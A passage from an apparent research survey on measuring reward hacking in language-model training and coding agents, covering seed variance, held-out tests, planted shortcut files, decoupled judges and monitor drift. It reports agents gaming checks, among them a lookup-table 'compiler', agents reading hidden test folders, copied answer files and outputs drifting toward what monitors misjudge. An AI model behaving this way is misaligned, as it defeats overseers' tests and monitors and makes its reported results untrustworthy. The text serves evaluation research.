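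The same weakness affects comparisons of programming performance, such as the one between the perfect monitor and the loophole-free baseline. Suppose, for illustration, that accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 3 points. The difference between two three-run averages then has a standard error of about 2.4 points from the seeds alone:

√(3²/3 + 3²/3) ≈ 2.4

Suppose variation between problems contributes a standard error of 1 point. A 3-point advantage then looks conclusive on a t-test across problems, at three standard errors, but it is only 1.1 standard errors when variation between training runs is also included.

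One analysis in the 2025 study does treat each training run as a single observation: the regression behind the finding that screening preserved about 2.3 points more programming performance than penalties did. This regression is better evidence about new runs than the t-tests are, although the lower end of its confidence interval is only 0.3 points. Runs with the same monitor probably resemble each other, which would make the true uncertainty somewhat larger.

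### Effects that change direction

Experiments outside reward hacking show how misleading a test within a single run can be. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to decide whether an assistant should speak or stay silent in a group conversation. To measure how much the decision depends on the model's written reasoning, they cut the reasoning off halfway or replaced it with neutral filler of the same length, and counted how often the decision changed. The "dependence gap" is the share of decisions that changed with filler minus the share that changed with half the reasoning. A positive gap means the content of the reasoning matters.

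They trained three models with a reward for correct decisions and three with an added bonus for depending on the reasoning.

| Seed | Reward for accuracy | Accuracy plus bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.046 | +0.080 |
| 2 | −0.070 | +0.110 |
| 3 | +0.110 | +0.063 |

Each of these six gaps is statistically significant when tested across the conversations in its own run. Yet under the accuracy reward, the gap is negative for one seed and positive for the other two. When each run counts as one observation, the average gap under that reward is 0.029, with a 95% interval from about −0.20 to +0.26. The bonus appears to raise the gap by 0.056, but the standard error of that difference is about 0.054. Its estimated effect was +0.18 with the second seed and −0.05 with the third, so a researcher with only one of those seeds could have concluded that the bonus raises the gap or that it lowers it. Mendi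 and Bent conclude that the training run is the right unit for comparing rewards.

A small average can also result from large effects that cancel out. *LocusRL* (Luan, Xin and colleagues, 2026) trained language-model players for Connect Four. One version learned from game results, while another also received a reward based on a second language model's scores for individual moves. Over the first three seeds, the extra reward lowered the win rate by 5.6 percentage points, from 75 wins in 180 games to 65.

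The whole deficit came from one seed, and all ten lost wins were copies of the same game. In that game, the player tried to use a full column, and after three failed attempts the software chose a legal move for it that missed an immediate win. The 180 games therefore provided far fewer than 180 independent observations.

Luan and colleagues then trained with seven more seeds. The extra reward helped in two, hurt in two and made no difference in three. The average effect was −0.24 points, but individual effects ranged from −17.2 to +16.7. With a spread that wide, the 95% interval for the average must extend at least nine points on either side, so an average near zero is weak evidence that the extra reward has little effect.

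Three seeds can be enough when an effect is very large. In another experiment, Luan and colleagues trained players with a rule-based reward for good moves and then with the sign of that reward reversed. The table gives wins out of 60 games.

| Seed | Game result only | With move reward | With reversed move reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | 30 | 1 |
| 2 | 27 | 27 | 1 |
| 3 | 38 | 27 | 3 |

Compared with training on game results alone, reversing the move reward made the player much worse in all three seeds, with a p-value of about 0.01 in a paired t-test. The ordinary move reward lowered the win rate by 10.6 points on average, which would matter in practice, but the same test gives a p-value of 0.19.

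### How quickly the uncertainty shrinks

Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) measured how confidence intervals narrow with more seeds in *CRAX*, a benchmark for training simulated robots to complete tasks within safety limits. The intervals narrowed quickly up to five seeds and only slowly after that, so the researchers used ten for most experiments.

The standard confidence interval for an average behaves similarly. If results across runs have a standard deviation of s, the 95% interval extends about 2.5s on either side of the average with three runs, 1.2s with five, 0.7s with ten and 0.5s with twenty. Increasing the number of runs from three to five cuts the interval roughly in half, while increasing it from ten to twenty shortens the interval by only about a third.

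This is a reasonable guide for outcomes that vary smoothly, such as the true reward of models that have all learned the task, but it can be badly wrong for hacking. Three clean runs have almost the same hacking rate, so their standard deviation is close to zero, and the formula gives a very narrow interval around zero even though the breakout rate could still be 63%. An experiment with enough seeds to estimate a mitigation's effect on learning may therefore have far too few to estimate how often the mitigation fails to prevent hacking.

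### When pairing by seed helps

Using the same seeds in both conditions makes a comparison more precise only if the paired outcomes are positively correlated. That correlation may be weak once the two language models start to write different answers.

The comparison of old and new seeds suggests that a shared seed can still influence penalized runs. The probe came from unmitigated runs, yet it behaved differently in penalized runs that shared their seeds than in those with new seeds. This may be because the order of the problems influences which hacks the model discovers. The evidence is indirect, comes from only three seeds, and concerns the form of the hacks rather than whether they break out.

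Pairing runs by seed can't help if every run in one condition has the same outcome. On the hard coding problems, every unmitigated run hacked, so the mitigated runs had no variation to correlate with. Pairing is more promising on the easier set, where six of ten unmitigated runs hacked. If the same six seeds also tended to hack under a mitigation, comparing seed by seed would remove much of the noise.

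When each run is classified as either hacked or clean, a common paired test is the sign test, which uses only the seeds whose outcome differs between the conditions. If three seeds all change from hacked to clean, its two-sided p-value is 0.25, compared with 0.10 from Fisher's test on the same six runs. The sign test needs six such changes, with none in the other direction, to get below 0.05. With few seeds, pairing can therefore make a real effect harder to detect.

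### When one run is enough

A single run can show that something is possible. The run in which hacking emerged under the 90% monitor proves that a penalty of this kind doesn't always prevent hacking, however many other runs show none. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) mentions a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell, which is enough to show that a rising reward doesn't guarantee progress.

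A single run with a mitigation can also help show whether it reduces performance, if other runs show how much results normally vary. Suppose ten loophole-free runs solve 20% of the test problems on average, with a standard deviation of 1 point. About 95% of further runs like these should fall within 2.4 points of the average. If a single mitigated run solves only 15%, the mitigation has probably reduced learning. This assumes that results vary about as much with the mitigation as without it, which is often reasonable for performance when no run has broken out or collapsed. For a large model that a developer can train only once, this may be the best comparison available.

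More test questions can also make a single run more informative. Verma recalls an evaluation whose ranking changed when it grew from 36 samples to 500. At 50% accuracy, that increase reduces the standard error from about 8 points to about 2 without any more training. But extra questions only make the measurement of one trained model more precise, and another seed might still produce a very different model.

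The argument for a single run is much weaker for breakouts. On the hard coding problems, all the unmitigated runs hacked, but with screening by a perfect monitor, four of ten did. Consistent results across seeds in one condition therefore don't guarantee consistent results in another, and after one clean run, a breakout rate of up to 95% is still plausible.

*Steering RL Training* includes several experiments with only one run each. In one, the prompt explained that the test function raises an error when a test fails, and the trained model hacked about 21% of the time, compared with an average of 79% for the original wording. The researchers called these single-run results tentative and ran no significance tests on them. With only one run, we can't tell whether the clearer wording discouraged hacking or the model just happened to find the loophole late with this seed.

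## Held-out tests and planted shortcuts in coding and data tasks

Unlike an arithmetic puzzle, a database or a compiler has no exact check. Developers usually judge such a program by a set of tests, and a coding agent that can see the tests can aim to pass them instead of building the program. To approximate the true reward, researchers keep a second set of tests hidden and run both sets on the finished program. Most of the studies below examine agents that have already finished training, but these agents can still optimize heavily against the visible tests by revising their programs over many attempts.

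### What the gap between two sets of tests measures

The usual measure is

gap = pass rate on visible tests − pass rate on held-out tests

A program that memorizes the visible answers has a large gap between its visible and held-out pass rates, but honest work produces a gap too. Suppose an agent's first draft passes 80% of both sets. The agent then fixes every visible failure, and those fixes also resolve half of the hidden ones. The program now passes 100% of the visible tests and 90% of the held-out tests, although the agent has only done what a good programmer would do.

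The held-out tests may also be harder. If a program gets each feature right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it passes 95% of the tests that need one feature but only 81% of those that need four (0.95⁴). The gap between visible and held-out pass rates therefore reflects ordinary bugs and differences in difficulty as well as cheating.

Comparing the gap with and without a mitigation doesn't fully solve this, because a mitigation could reduce the gap just by making the model a better programmer. In the example, the gap shrinks from 14 points to 3 if the program gets each feature right 99% of the time.

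### SpecBench

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, with reference solutions ranging from about 1,500 lines for a JSON parser to about 110,000 for an operating-system kernel. Each task has a written specification, visible tests that each cover one feature (59 on average), and held-out tests that mostly combine features (93 on average). For a database, separate visible tests cover joining tables, grouping rows and filtering the groups, while a held-out test may need all three in one query.

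The researchers tested three agents: OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source OpenCode, which they ran with several models. An outer program repeatedly prompted the agent for improvements and selected which version to build on. Over about 2,000 runs, visible scores were close to 100% in most settings, but held-out scores varied widely. Claude Code's held-out scores were 43 to 48 points below its visible scores.

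According to the paper's abstract, the gap grows by 28 points for every tenfold increase in code size. In the main text, the figure is 27 points and describes the trend in the 90th percentile, the gap that only one run in ten exceeds. Code size is a weak predictor, with an R² of 0.21. Zhao and colleagues think the gap grows because larger programs have many more connections between their parts. Those connections would make honest programs fail more often too, so the trend doesn't measure how cheating grows.

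The clearest hack came from Codex on the C compiler task. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table and wrote a "compiler" that looked them up. This lookup program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The outer program chose the table because it scored higher on the visible tests. Selecting on the proxy favored a hack without any training, as with best-of-n sampling.

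Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, an agent wrote separate code for each feature and the pieces didn't work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, partly because its grouping code couldn't use columns from a joined table. Zhao and colleagues include this in their measure of reward hacking, though they say the agent wasn't hacking deliberately.

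### Would an honest program pass both sets?

SpecBench treats any gap between visible and held-out test results as reward hacking, on the premise that an honest program that passes the visible tests should also pass the held-out ones. This premise has some support, since the specification covers the combined uses and every task has a reference program that passes both sets. But the reference program only proves that passing both is possible, and an honest programmer who stops when the visible tests pass could easily fail some held-out tests.

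Zhao and colleagues tried adding tests of combined features to the visible set. If agents had neglected combinations only because no visible test required them, the gap should have shrunk. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on one database task, but that task has just 11 held-out tests, so the change amounts to about three tests. The gap grew by 25 points on the C compiler and barely moved on several other tasks. The researchers concluded that some combinations are hard to implement, in which case the gap reflects a lack of skill.

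They also tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision, developed against a different test suite. It passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Its developers hadn't optimized it against SpecBench's visible tests, so gaming those tests can't explain the 14.5-point gap. Almost all of it came from tests of whether the compiler rejects invalid programs, which is a separate requirement of the C language, not a combination of features in the visible tests. Zhao and colleagues regard this as hacking of the other suite, which has no tests of invalid programs, but an ordinary oversight would produce the same gap.

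Under one of the search strategies, the median gap for agents on this task was 55 points. Judging by the supervised compiler, perhaps 15 of those points could arise without any gaming of the visible tests. This is a rough guide at best, since the supervised compiler was a much larger project.

A third set of tests would separate the possibilities better. It would contain new tests of single features, also hidden from the agent.

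| Program | Visible tests | New single-feature tests | Combined-feature tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table of stored answers | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Features that don't work together | Pass | Mostly pass | Fail |
| Working program | Pass | Pass | Pass |

### Telling a hack from a bug

Khalifa and colleagues tested their trained models on HumanEval and a set of LeetCode problems, showing up to three tests per problem and hiding the rest. A program that passes the visible tests and fails the hidden ones may just have a bug, so they looked for further evidence of reward hacking.

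In one problem, the visible tests require an answer of 6 for the list [1, 2, 3] and 14 for the list [1, 4, 9]. A model hacks these tests with a solution that returns 6 for the first list, 14 for the second, and 0 for any other.

Another problem is to compute how long a character in a game stays poisoned, given the times of the attacks and how long each one lasts. The attacks in the visible tests never overlap. The model's solution tries to account for overlaps but does so incorrectly. The solution contains no values copied from the tests, so Khalifa and colleagues treat the error as an ordinary bug.

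They used a language model, GPT-5-nano, as a judge to make this distinction across all the solutions. The judge saw the solution and both sets of tests, and flagged code that copied values from the visible tests or returned a fixed answer designed to pass them. The researchers then compared its verdicts with human labels, using Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

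A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Across eight models and both benchmarks, kappa ranged from 0.60 to 0.81, which Khalifa and colleagues describe as moderate to substantial agreement.

The correction for chance matters most when hacks are rare. On the LeetCode problems, the judge and the human labels agreed on 96% of one model's solutions, but kappa was only 0.60. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 90% agreement, because the judge and the human labelers both marked almost every solution as honest.

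Six of the paper's eight HumanEval results report a kappa that is too high for the agreement rate, if each solution was labeled simply as a hack or not a hack. For one model, the paper gives 75% agreement and a kappa of 0.70, but with two labels, 75% agreement can't produce a kappa above about 0.53. Either the labels had more categories or some of the figures are wrong. The LeetCode figures are consistent.

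### Shortcuts planted in data

Researchers who plant the shortcut themselves know what a hack should look like. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, asked agents to build statistical models that predict a target from 50 features. The agents could repeatedly check their scores on a public test set, which contained a shortcut that the held-out data lacked. There were three kinds of task:

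- In the entity task, several rows come from the same source, such as a user. Each source raises or lowers the target by an amount that the features can't predict. The same sources appear in the training and public data, but the held-out data has new ones.
- In the duplicate task, each public row is a near copy of some training rows and has exactly the same target.
- In the no-signal task, the labels are random, so a model can beat 50% accuracy only by luck or by fitting the public labels.

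The entity task shows why the gap between public and held-out scores can mislead on its own. The features account for 40% of the variance in the target, the source for another 40%, and noise for the rest. An honest model that uses only the features has a typical error of √0.6, or about 0.77 standard deviations. Averaging the four training targets from the same source reduces the error on public rows to 0.50. That average isn't available for held-out rows, so a model that relied on it entirely would have an error of about 1 there. But a model that learned both the features and the source effects could have an error of 0.50 on public rows and still only about 0.77 on held-out rows. Despite the gap, its held-out predictions would be as good as the honest model's. A fair test therefore also needs an honest model's held-out score, just as a training experiment needs a loophole-free baseline.

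Prasad and colleagues ran seven agents a total of 1,258 times, and two language-model judges classified 57.1% of the runs as reward hacking on average. In the two tasks that measure error, the median gap was 1.005 for runs labeled as hacking and 0.012 for the others. Prasad and colleagues call this result a coherence check, not independent validation, because the judges saw the held-out scores and were instructed to flag a submission that showed the expected gap even if its code was clean. Their human check produced only 25 usable labels, mostly on difficult cases, and each judge agreed with 19 of them.

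Some uses of the shortcut were also arguably not cheating. The basic instructions allowed use of the public test labels only through the scoring program, but they left out that the held-out data would come from new sources. Statisticians routinely use a customer's past results to predict that customer's next one.

In half of the runs, the researchers added a rule that gains from duplication, overlapping sources or similar shortcuts didn't count as success. The hacking rate was 54.0% with the rule and 60.2% without it. The 54.0% figure is better evidence of hacking, because those agents had been clearly told not to use the shortcut. The rule was a weak mitigation overall. GPT-5.4's rate fell by 24 points, but four of the other six agents showed no significant change, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate rose by 8 points, which could be chance.

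### Shortcuts planted in files

Researchers may not need a judge to detect reward hacking if they use a planted file. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) modified 89 tasks from Terminal Bench, a benchmark of practical command-line work. They put the reference solution and the grader's tests in a folder called `admin/` and installed software that records any access to them. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* had earlier used a similar design in games.

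Each flag proves that the agent accessed a planted file. But the software can't detect other kinds of cheating, so the rates are a lower bound on hacking.

A flag also doesn't establish intent. Roth and colleagues describe the folder's README file as a notice not to explore the folder, but the text they print only explains what the folder contains. In one run without a warning in the prompt, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, disclosed this in its final report and offered to redo the task without them. The flag shows that the agent read the tests, but whether this was a hack depends on what the agent had permission to do.

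Roth and colleagues tested warnings of increasing detail as a mitigation. GPT-5.6 Sol accessed the planted files in 34.5% of runs with no warning. The rate fell to 15.9% with a general warning against exploiting vulnerabilities, 5.7% with a hint about leaked information, and zero when the prompt ruled out solution and test files. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rate rose from 47.7% to 59.8% with the general warning, and 16.3% of runs still triggered a flag when the prompt explicitly prohibited reading the folder. The researchers consider the general warning the most realistic test, because developers can't name a loophole they don't know about.

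They also ran four of their five models on two other benchmarks. All four hacked in at most 2% of samples on EvilGenie. On ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the specification and only cheating can pass them, the same models hacked in 78% to 100% of samples. A low hacking rate on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave on a different kind of shortcut.

### When held-out tests miss a hack

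An agent that copies a correct solution passes the held-out tests as well, so its gap is zero. In one task from *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), the agent has to search a large log for certain records. OpenAI's o3 found a file that contained the answers and copied them. The answers were right, so the run counted as correct, and only the record of which files the agent had read showed the leak.

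Thaman reports correctness and exploitation separately. Restricting access and making similar changes to the environment lowered the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative reduction of 88%, without lowering task success. In the log task, o3 solved the problem legitimately once the answer file was removed.

As detectors of reward hacking, held-out tests can thus err by passing a copied solution or by failing an honest one with a bug. This may explain why *EvilGenie*, as Zhao and colleagues report, found language-model judges better than held-out tests at detecting reward hacking. A judge can look for copied values in the code, while a test checks only the program's behavior. Running more tests is still the more direct way to find out whether the program works.

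### Hacking or overfitting in a security agent

A fall in held-out performance can also come from overfitting, in which a model learns details of its training problems that don't apply elsewhere. Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, trained a small model to gain administrator ("root") access to a Linux computer from an ordinary account. They generated many practice computers with known weaknesses and set aside others for testing, which had different passwords, file names and vulnerable programs.

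They compared four rewards. The basic reward was for gaining root access, with a small penalty for invalid commands. The others added a bonus for using fewer rounds of interaction, a bonus for using less computing time, or both. The table gives the success rate within 20 rounds on the reserved computers, based on 100 attempts per checkpoint.

| Reward | Selected checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|
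| Root access only | 88% | 83% |
| With round bonus | 90% | 75% |
| With time bonus | 90% | 87% |
| With both bonuses | 87% | 79% |

Success on the training computers stayed high for all four rewards, while success on the held-out computers fell. Normann and colleagues interpret this as overfitting, which is probably right for the basic reward. The training program confirmed root access by checking a secret that only an administrator could read, so the training successes appear to have been real.

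Measuring the proxy reward on new problems helps distinguish reward hacking from overfitting. A fake `run_tests()` function still earns reward on new problems, whereas an overfitted model earns less. Here, the decline appeared in the same root-access check that supplied most of the training reward.

The round bonus is a less clear case. Agents trained with it often tried familiar attacks before looking for evidence of the weakness. This saves rounds if the guess is right, and guesses are more likely to be right on computers like those in training. Normann and colleagues suggest that the agents were minimizing rounds at the expense of adapting to what they found. This is close to reward hacking, because the bonus was meant to encourage efficiency and instead rewarded guessing. But the agents still had to gain root access to earn the bonus, so by the definition used here, their behavior is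 better described as overfitting that a badly chosen bonus made worse.

The size of the effect is uncertain. The researchers selected each checkpoint partly for its success on these same reserved computers, so the higher figures probably include some luck, and the 5-point fall under the basic reward could easily be noise. Comparing results only at the end of training avoids this problem, and in that comparison the round bonus lowered success by 8 points, both with and without the time bonus. Pooling the two comparisons gives a difference of about two standard errors, but the standard error covers only the randomness of the test attempts, and another training seed could change the result.

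### Three results from the same runs

In June 2026, the evaluation organization METR (2026) tried to measure the abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended heavily on how it treated cheating. METR estimates a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

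R&D World reports the estimates under three scoring rules:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours |

The highest of the three estimates is about 24 times the lowest. Discarding the cheating runs meant losing data from some of the most informative tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The confidence interval for the 71-hour estimate ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR didn't consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement.

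Counting cheating as success gives the proxy reward, while counting it as failure measures how often the agent completes the task honestly when it is free to cheat. Discarding it may leave the easier tasks, which is also a weakness of the skill measure in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*. None of these rules measures what the agent could do if cheating were impossible.

The choice of rule can even reverse the conclusion about a mitigation. In an invented example, an agent makes 20 attempts at some long tasks and cheats in 10 of them. A mitigation then turns five of the cheating attempts into honest ones, which succeed as often as the agent's other honest attempts.

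| | Before mitigation | After mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Honest successes | 4 | 6 |
| Honest failures | 6 | 9 |
| Cheating attempts | 10 | 5 |
| Score if cheating counts as failure | 20% | 30% |
| Score if cheating is discarded | 40% | 40% |
| Score if cheating counts as success | 70% | 55% |

The same mitigation appears to improve performance, leave it unchanged or reduce it, depending on the scoring rule. Researchers who choose the rule after seeing the results can pick the conclusion they prefer, so they need to set the rule in advance, as METR did with its standard rule. They also need to decide beforehand how to detect cheating. METR's standard rule counts undetected cheating runs as successes, so a mitigation that only made cheating harder to spot would raise the score.

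## Evaluators that are independent of the training reward

Holding an evaluator out of training stops the model from optimizing against it directly. But if the evaluator makes the same errors as the proxy reward used in training, its score will rise with the proxy even when the model gets no better at the task. A decoupled evaluator is a held-out evaluator whose errors are also largely independent of the proxy's.

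### How shared errors inflate a score

Suppose the proxy and the evaluator each measure the true reward with some error:

proxy = true reward + proxy error

evaluator = true reward + evaluator error

Let the true reward and both errors be normally distributed with mean zero. The errors are independent of the true reward but have a correlation of ρ with each other. Now select answers with a proxy score of p. With normal distributions, the expected value of any quantity among these answers is p times its covariance with the proxy, divided by the proxy's variance. This gives

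expected true reward = p × Var(true) / [Var(true) + Var(proxy error)]

expected evaluator error = p × ρ × SD(proxy error) × SD(evaluator error) / [Var(true) + Var(proxy error)]

If all three variances are 1 and the proxy score is 2, the true gain is 1 on average and the evaluator's average score is 1 + ρ. With ρ = 0, the evaluator is right on average. With ρ = 0.5, its average score is 1.5, so a third of the measured gain isn't real. With ρ = 1, its score is 2, the same as the proxy's.

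Testing on more questions doesn't reduce the inflation, because it is a bias rather than noise. Using a panel of judges doesn't reduce it either if each judge's errors have the same correlation with the proxy's errors, since the panel's average is still 1 + ρ.

Shared errors also make effective mitigations look worse in comparisons than they are. Suppose training raises the average true reward by t and the average proxy error by e. If the proxy's and evaluator's errors have unit variance and stay related as they were before training, the evaluator's average score rises by t + ρe. The figures below are invented.

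| | True gain | Rise in proxy error | Proxy gain | Evaluator gain, ρ = 0 | Evaluator gain, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmitigated run | 1.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Mitigated run | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.75 |

The mitigated model is better, but the evaluator with ρ = 0.5 ranks it lower because the unmitigated model exploits errors that the evaluator shares with the training reward. In this example, the evaluator ranks the two correctly only if ρ is below 0.2.

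Researchers can't estimate ρ, the correlation between the two scorers' errors, just from how well the scorers agree. If the true reward and both errors have unit variance, the correlation between the scores is (1 + ρ)/2, so a correlation of 0.9 means that ρ is 0.8. But independent errors with a variance of about 0.11 would produce the same correlation. Telling these cases apart requires knowing the true reward for at least some answers. Those answers should come from the trained model, because rare hacks barely affect ρ until training makes them common.

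### Degrees of separation

The table lists evaluators roughly in order of how far they are from the training reward.

| Evaluator | What it removes | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| The same scorer on new prompts | Gains from memorizing the training prompts | Every flaw in the scorer |
| A retrained scorer | Accidents of one training run, and labeling mistakes if the labels are new | Biases of the labelers, the instructions and the model family |
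| A model from another family | Quirks of one developer's data and design | Weaknesses that language models have in common |
| A different kind of evidence, such as running the code, reference answers or people | Mistakes that come from judging how an answer reads | Gaps in the tests, wrong reference answers and people's own mistakes |
| A scorer the model can't reach or alter | Edited tests and leaked answers | Every error the scorer makes without interference |

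The varied results of Coste and colleagues' five reward models showed that retraining changes some errors, but all five models learned from the same labels, including the wrong ones.

Switching to an evaluator from another model family may help less than hoped. Wong and colleagues examined three runs in which the judge Qwen3 235B supplied the penalty, and its accuracy fell by 43% during training. They then gave the models' answers to three judges from other developers that were not used in those runs.

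| Judge | Loss of accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B, used in training | 43% | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 34% | 19% to 50% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 33% | 14% to 51% |
| GLM 5.1 | 30% | 12% to 48% |

The other judges lost 70% to 80% as much accuracy as the one used in training. The intervals are wide, and the researchers suggest that stronger judges or better prompts might help. The judges also used the same prompt, which could explain some of their shared errors.

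Giving judges a different kind of evidence can expose mistakes that changing the judges would not. The survey *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) describes a simulated robot hand meant to grasp an object. People rated its attempts from flat images, and it learned to place itself between the camera and the object instead of reaching for it. New raters looking at the same images would probably make the same mistake, but a second camera angle would reveal it immediately.

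Whether an evaluator provides different evidence depends on the proxy. If the reward comes from unit tests, a hidden set of tests is still the same kind of evidence, so it misses copied solutions.

Every evaluator also needs protection from tampering, although this won't correct a flawed judge. In the LeetCode environment, the original tests are excellent evidence of whether the code works, but only if the model's own `run_tests()` function can't replace them.

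### One model, several accuracies

In many open-source training pipelines, the function that computes the reward also reports the model's accuracy, so the evaluator has the same errors as the proxy. A small experiment in June 2026 showed how misleading this can be. A researcher used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The prompt asked the model to reason step by step and put its final answer between two tags.

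The table shows results before and after training with three different rewards. A response counts as accurate if its last number is the correct answer.

| Training reward | Format compliance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Format only | 0.438 → 1.000 | 0.228 → 0.025 |
| Correct number anywhere in the response | 0.390 → 0.062 | 0.258 → 0.335 |
| 70% correct number, 30% format | 0.390 → 0.838 | 0.258 → 0.325 |

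The format-only reward reached a perfect score while the model lost nearly all of its ability to solve the problems, with most of the loss in the first 20 steps. This is an extreme case because the reward didn't depend on the answer at all, but a developer who saw only the reward would have called the run a complete success.

The researcher also compared three ways of extracting the model's answer, using Claude Haiku 4.5's labels of the final answer in 500 responses as the reference. Haiku's labels had matched the researcher's own on 48 of 50 responses, and the researcher was wrong on the other two. Based on Haiku's labels, 28% of responses were correct. Accepting the correct number anywhere in the response gives 38%, because the number can appear in the working. Taking the last number gives 27%, and accepting only a tagged answer gives 9%, because most responses lacked the tags.

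Training with the tagged-answer reward raised the model's score on that reward from 0.100 to 0.270. But the share of responses in the right format rose from 41.7% to 89.0%. Among correctly formatted responses, accuracy rose only from about 24% to 30%, so most of the apparent improvement came from using the tags more often.

To test whether the most accurate way of reading answers is also the best reward, the researcher trained one model with each method. Haiku then judged each model's most likely response, and the last-number rule scored randomly sampled responses.

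| Training reward | Haiku, most likely response | Last number, random responses |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.460 | 0.265 |
| Correct number anywhere | 0.460 | 0.343 |
| Correct last number | 0.320 | 0.325 |
| Correct tagged number | 0.480 | 0.282 |

The model trained on the tagged-number reward scored best on the first measure but worst of the three trained models on the second. However, the two columns differ in both the scorer and how the model generated its responses. The last-number rule gives the untrained model about 0.44 on its most likely responses, close to Haiku's 0.46, so how the responses were generated explains most of the difference in level between the columns.

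The rankings are weak evidence. Each reward had one training run with one seed, and Haiku's column is based on 50 test problems, so each score in it has a standard error of about 7 points. The gap between 0.460 and 0.480 is a difference of one problem. Only the collapse under the format reward is large enough to take seriously from one run.

### Monitor accuracy before and during training

The judge in *Steering RL Training* identified hacks with 67% accuracy when tested before training. During training, its accuracy fell to about 50%, although it still caught about 85% to 95% of the hacks. The researchers had too few runs to tell why accuracy fell.

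One possible reason is that the mix of answers changed. Suppose a judge catches 90% of hacks but also flags 56% of honest answers. It is right 67% of the time if half the answers are hacks, but only 49% if one in ten is. Researchers should therefore report a monitor's detection rate and false-alarm rate separately, since overall accuracy can change even if both rates stay the same.

The mix of hacks and honest answers probably doesn't explain the whole effect. A judge that recognizes hacks better than honest answers should become more accurate as hacks spread, but in runs where hacking took over, monitors lost about 16 points of accuracy between the start and end of training. More likely, training in those runs favored whatever earned reward, including hacks the monitor missed, so the model's outputs drifted toward answers the monitor misjudged.

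Wong and colleagues separated this drift from ordinary inaccuracy by simulating monitors with random errors. These monitors err equally often on every kind of answer, so training has no pattern to exploit. At 70% or 90% accuracy, they suppressed hacking and preserved performance at least as well as realistic monitors that had been equally or more accurate before training.

This doesn't mean that a 70% monitor is good enough. In the coding environment, a hack would earn about 1.4 on average under the random 70% monitor, while an honest attempt by a model that solves 35% of the problems would earn 0.65. Matching the realistic monitors is also weak evidence that a monitor works, since the model hacked in most runs with them.

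The 2025 probe suppressed hacking better than a more accurate monitor whose errors were random, which seems to suggest the opposite. But that result comes from three seeds, and a probe trained on the loophole itself may make few errors that matter.

A judge's accuracy before training also didn't predict how well it would work in training. Wong and colleagues' four judges assessed existing answers about equally well, but models trained with penalties from GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of the test problems, while those trained with penalties from Qwen3 235B solved 12.7%. The researchers recommend choosing judges for robustness and independent errors, not just accuracy.

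A training monitor is therefore unsuitable for reporting the result. Once its verdicts affect the reward, its errors are part of the proxy's errors, so ρ is close to 1 for the behavior it is meant to measure. Suppose 50 of every 100 answers are hacks before training and the monitor flags 45 of them. After training with a penalty, 40 are hacks but the monitor flags only 4. The monitor's count has fallen by 91%, while actual hacking has fallen by 20%. Wong and colleagues counted hacks with the original tests, which let them see that their penalties often failed.

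### Separate judges in practice

Some researchers now use different models for the training reward and the final evaluation. In *MedAD-R1*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a small model to answer multiple-choice questions about medical images and explain its reasoning. A third of the reward depends on the quality of the reasoning. MedGemma-4B, a medical model, scores this on five yes-or-no criteria, including whether the image supports the reasoning.

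The model might adapt to MedGemma's preferences, so three other models evaluate the result. These judges receive the question, the options and the reasoning, but not the image or the model's answer. Each judge infers which option the reasoning supports, and the reasoning counts as consistent if the majority's choice matches the model's answer.

| Training | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples only | 90.89% | 94.35% |
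| Plus a reward for correct answers | 92.76% | 93.71% |
| Plus a reward for good reasoning | 95.12% | 97.26% |

This design changes the task as well as the judge. If the model had only learned to write text that MedGemma scores highly, there is no obvious reason why three other models would infer the answer more easily. The rise in consistency is therefore fairly good evidence that the reasoning better supports the answers.

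Consistency between a model's reasoning and its answer isn't evidence that the reasoning is true. A model that invents a tumor and then answers "tumor" is consistent, and judges who can't see the image won't notice that the tumor is invented. The same judges also score the reasoning with the image in view, but their instructions are almost identical to MedGemma's, so any flaw in the wording would affect both the judges and MedGemma.

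Two of the judges come from the Qwen and InternVL families, as do the models that Zhang and colleagues train. This probably matters little for the table, because all three versions started from the same Qwen model, so any bias toward related models should largely cancel out.

The checks on the judges offer limited reassurance because they used answers written before reinforcement learning, when a judge is easiest to trust. On such answers, MedGemma agreed with human labels 96% of the time, and the three evaluation judges agreed with each other about 90% of the time. Agreement between judges can also come from shared errors.

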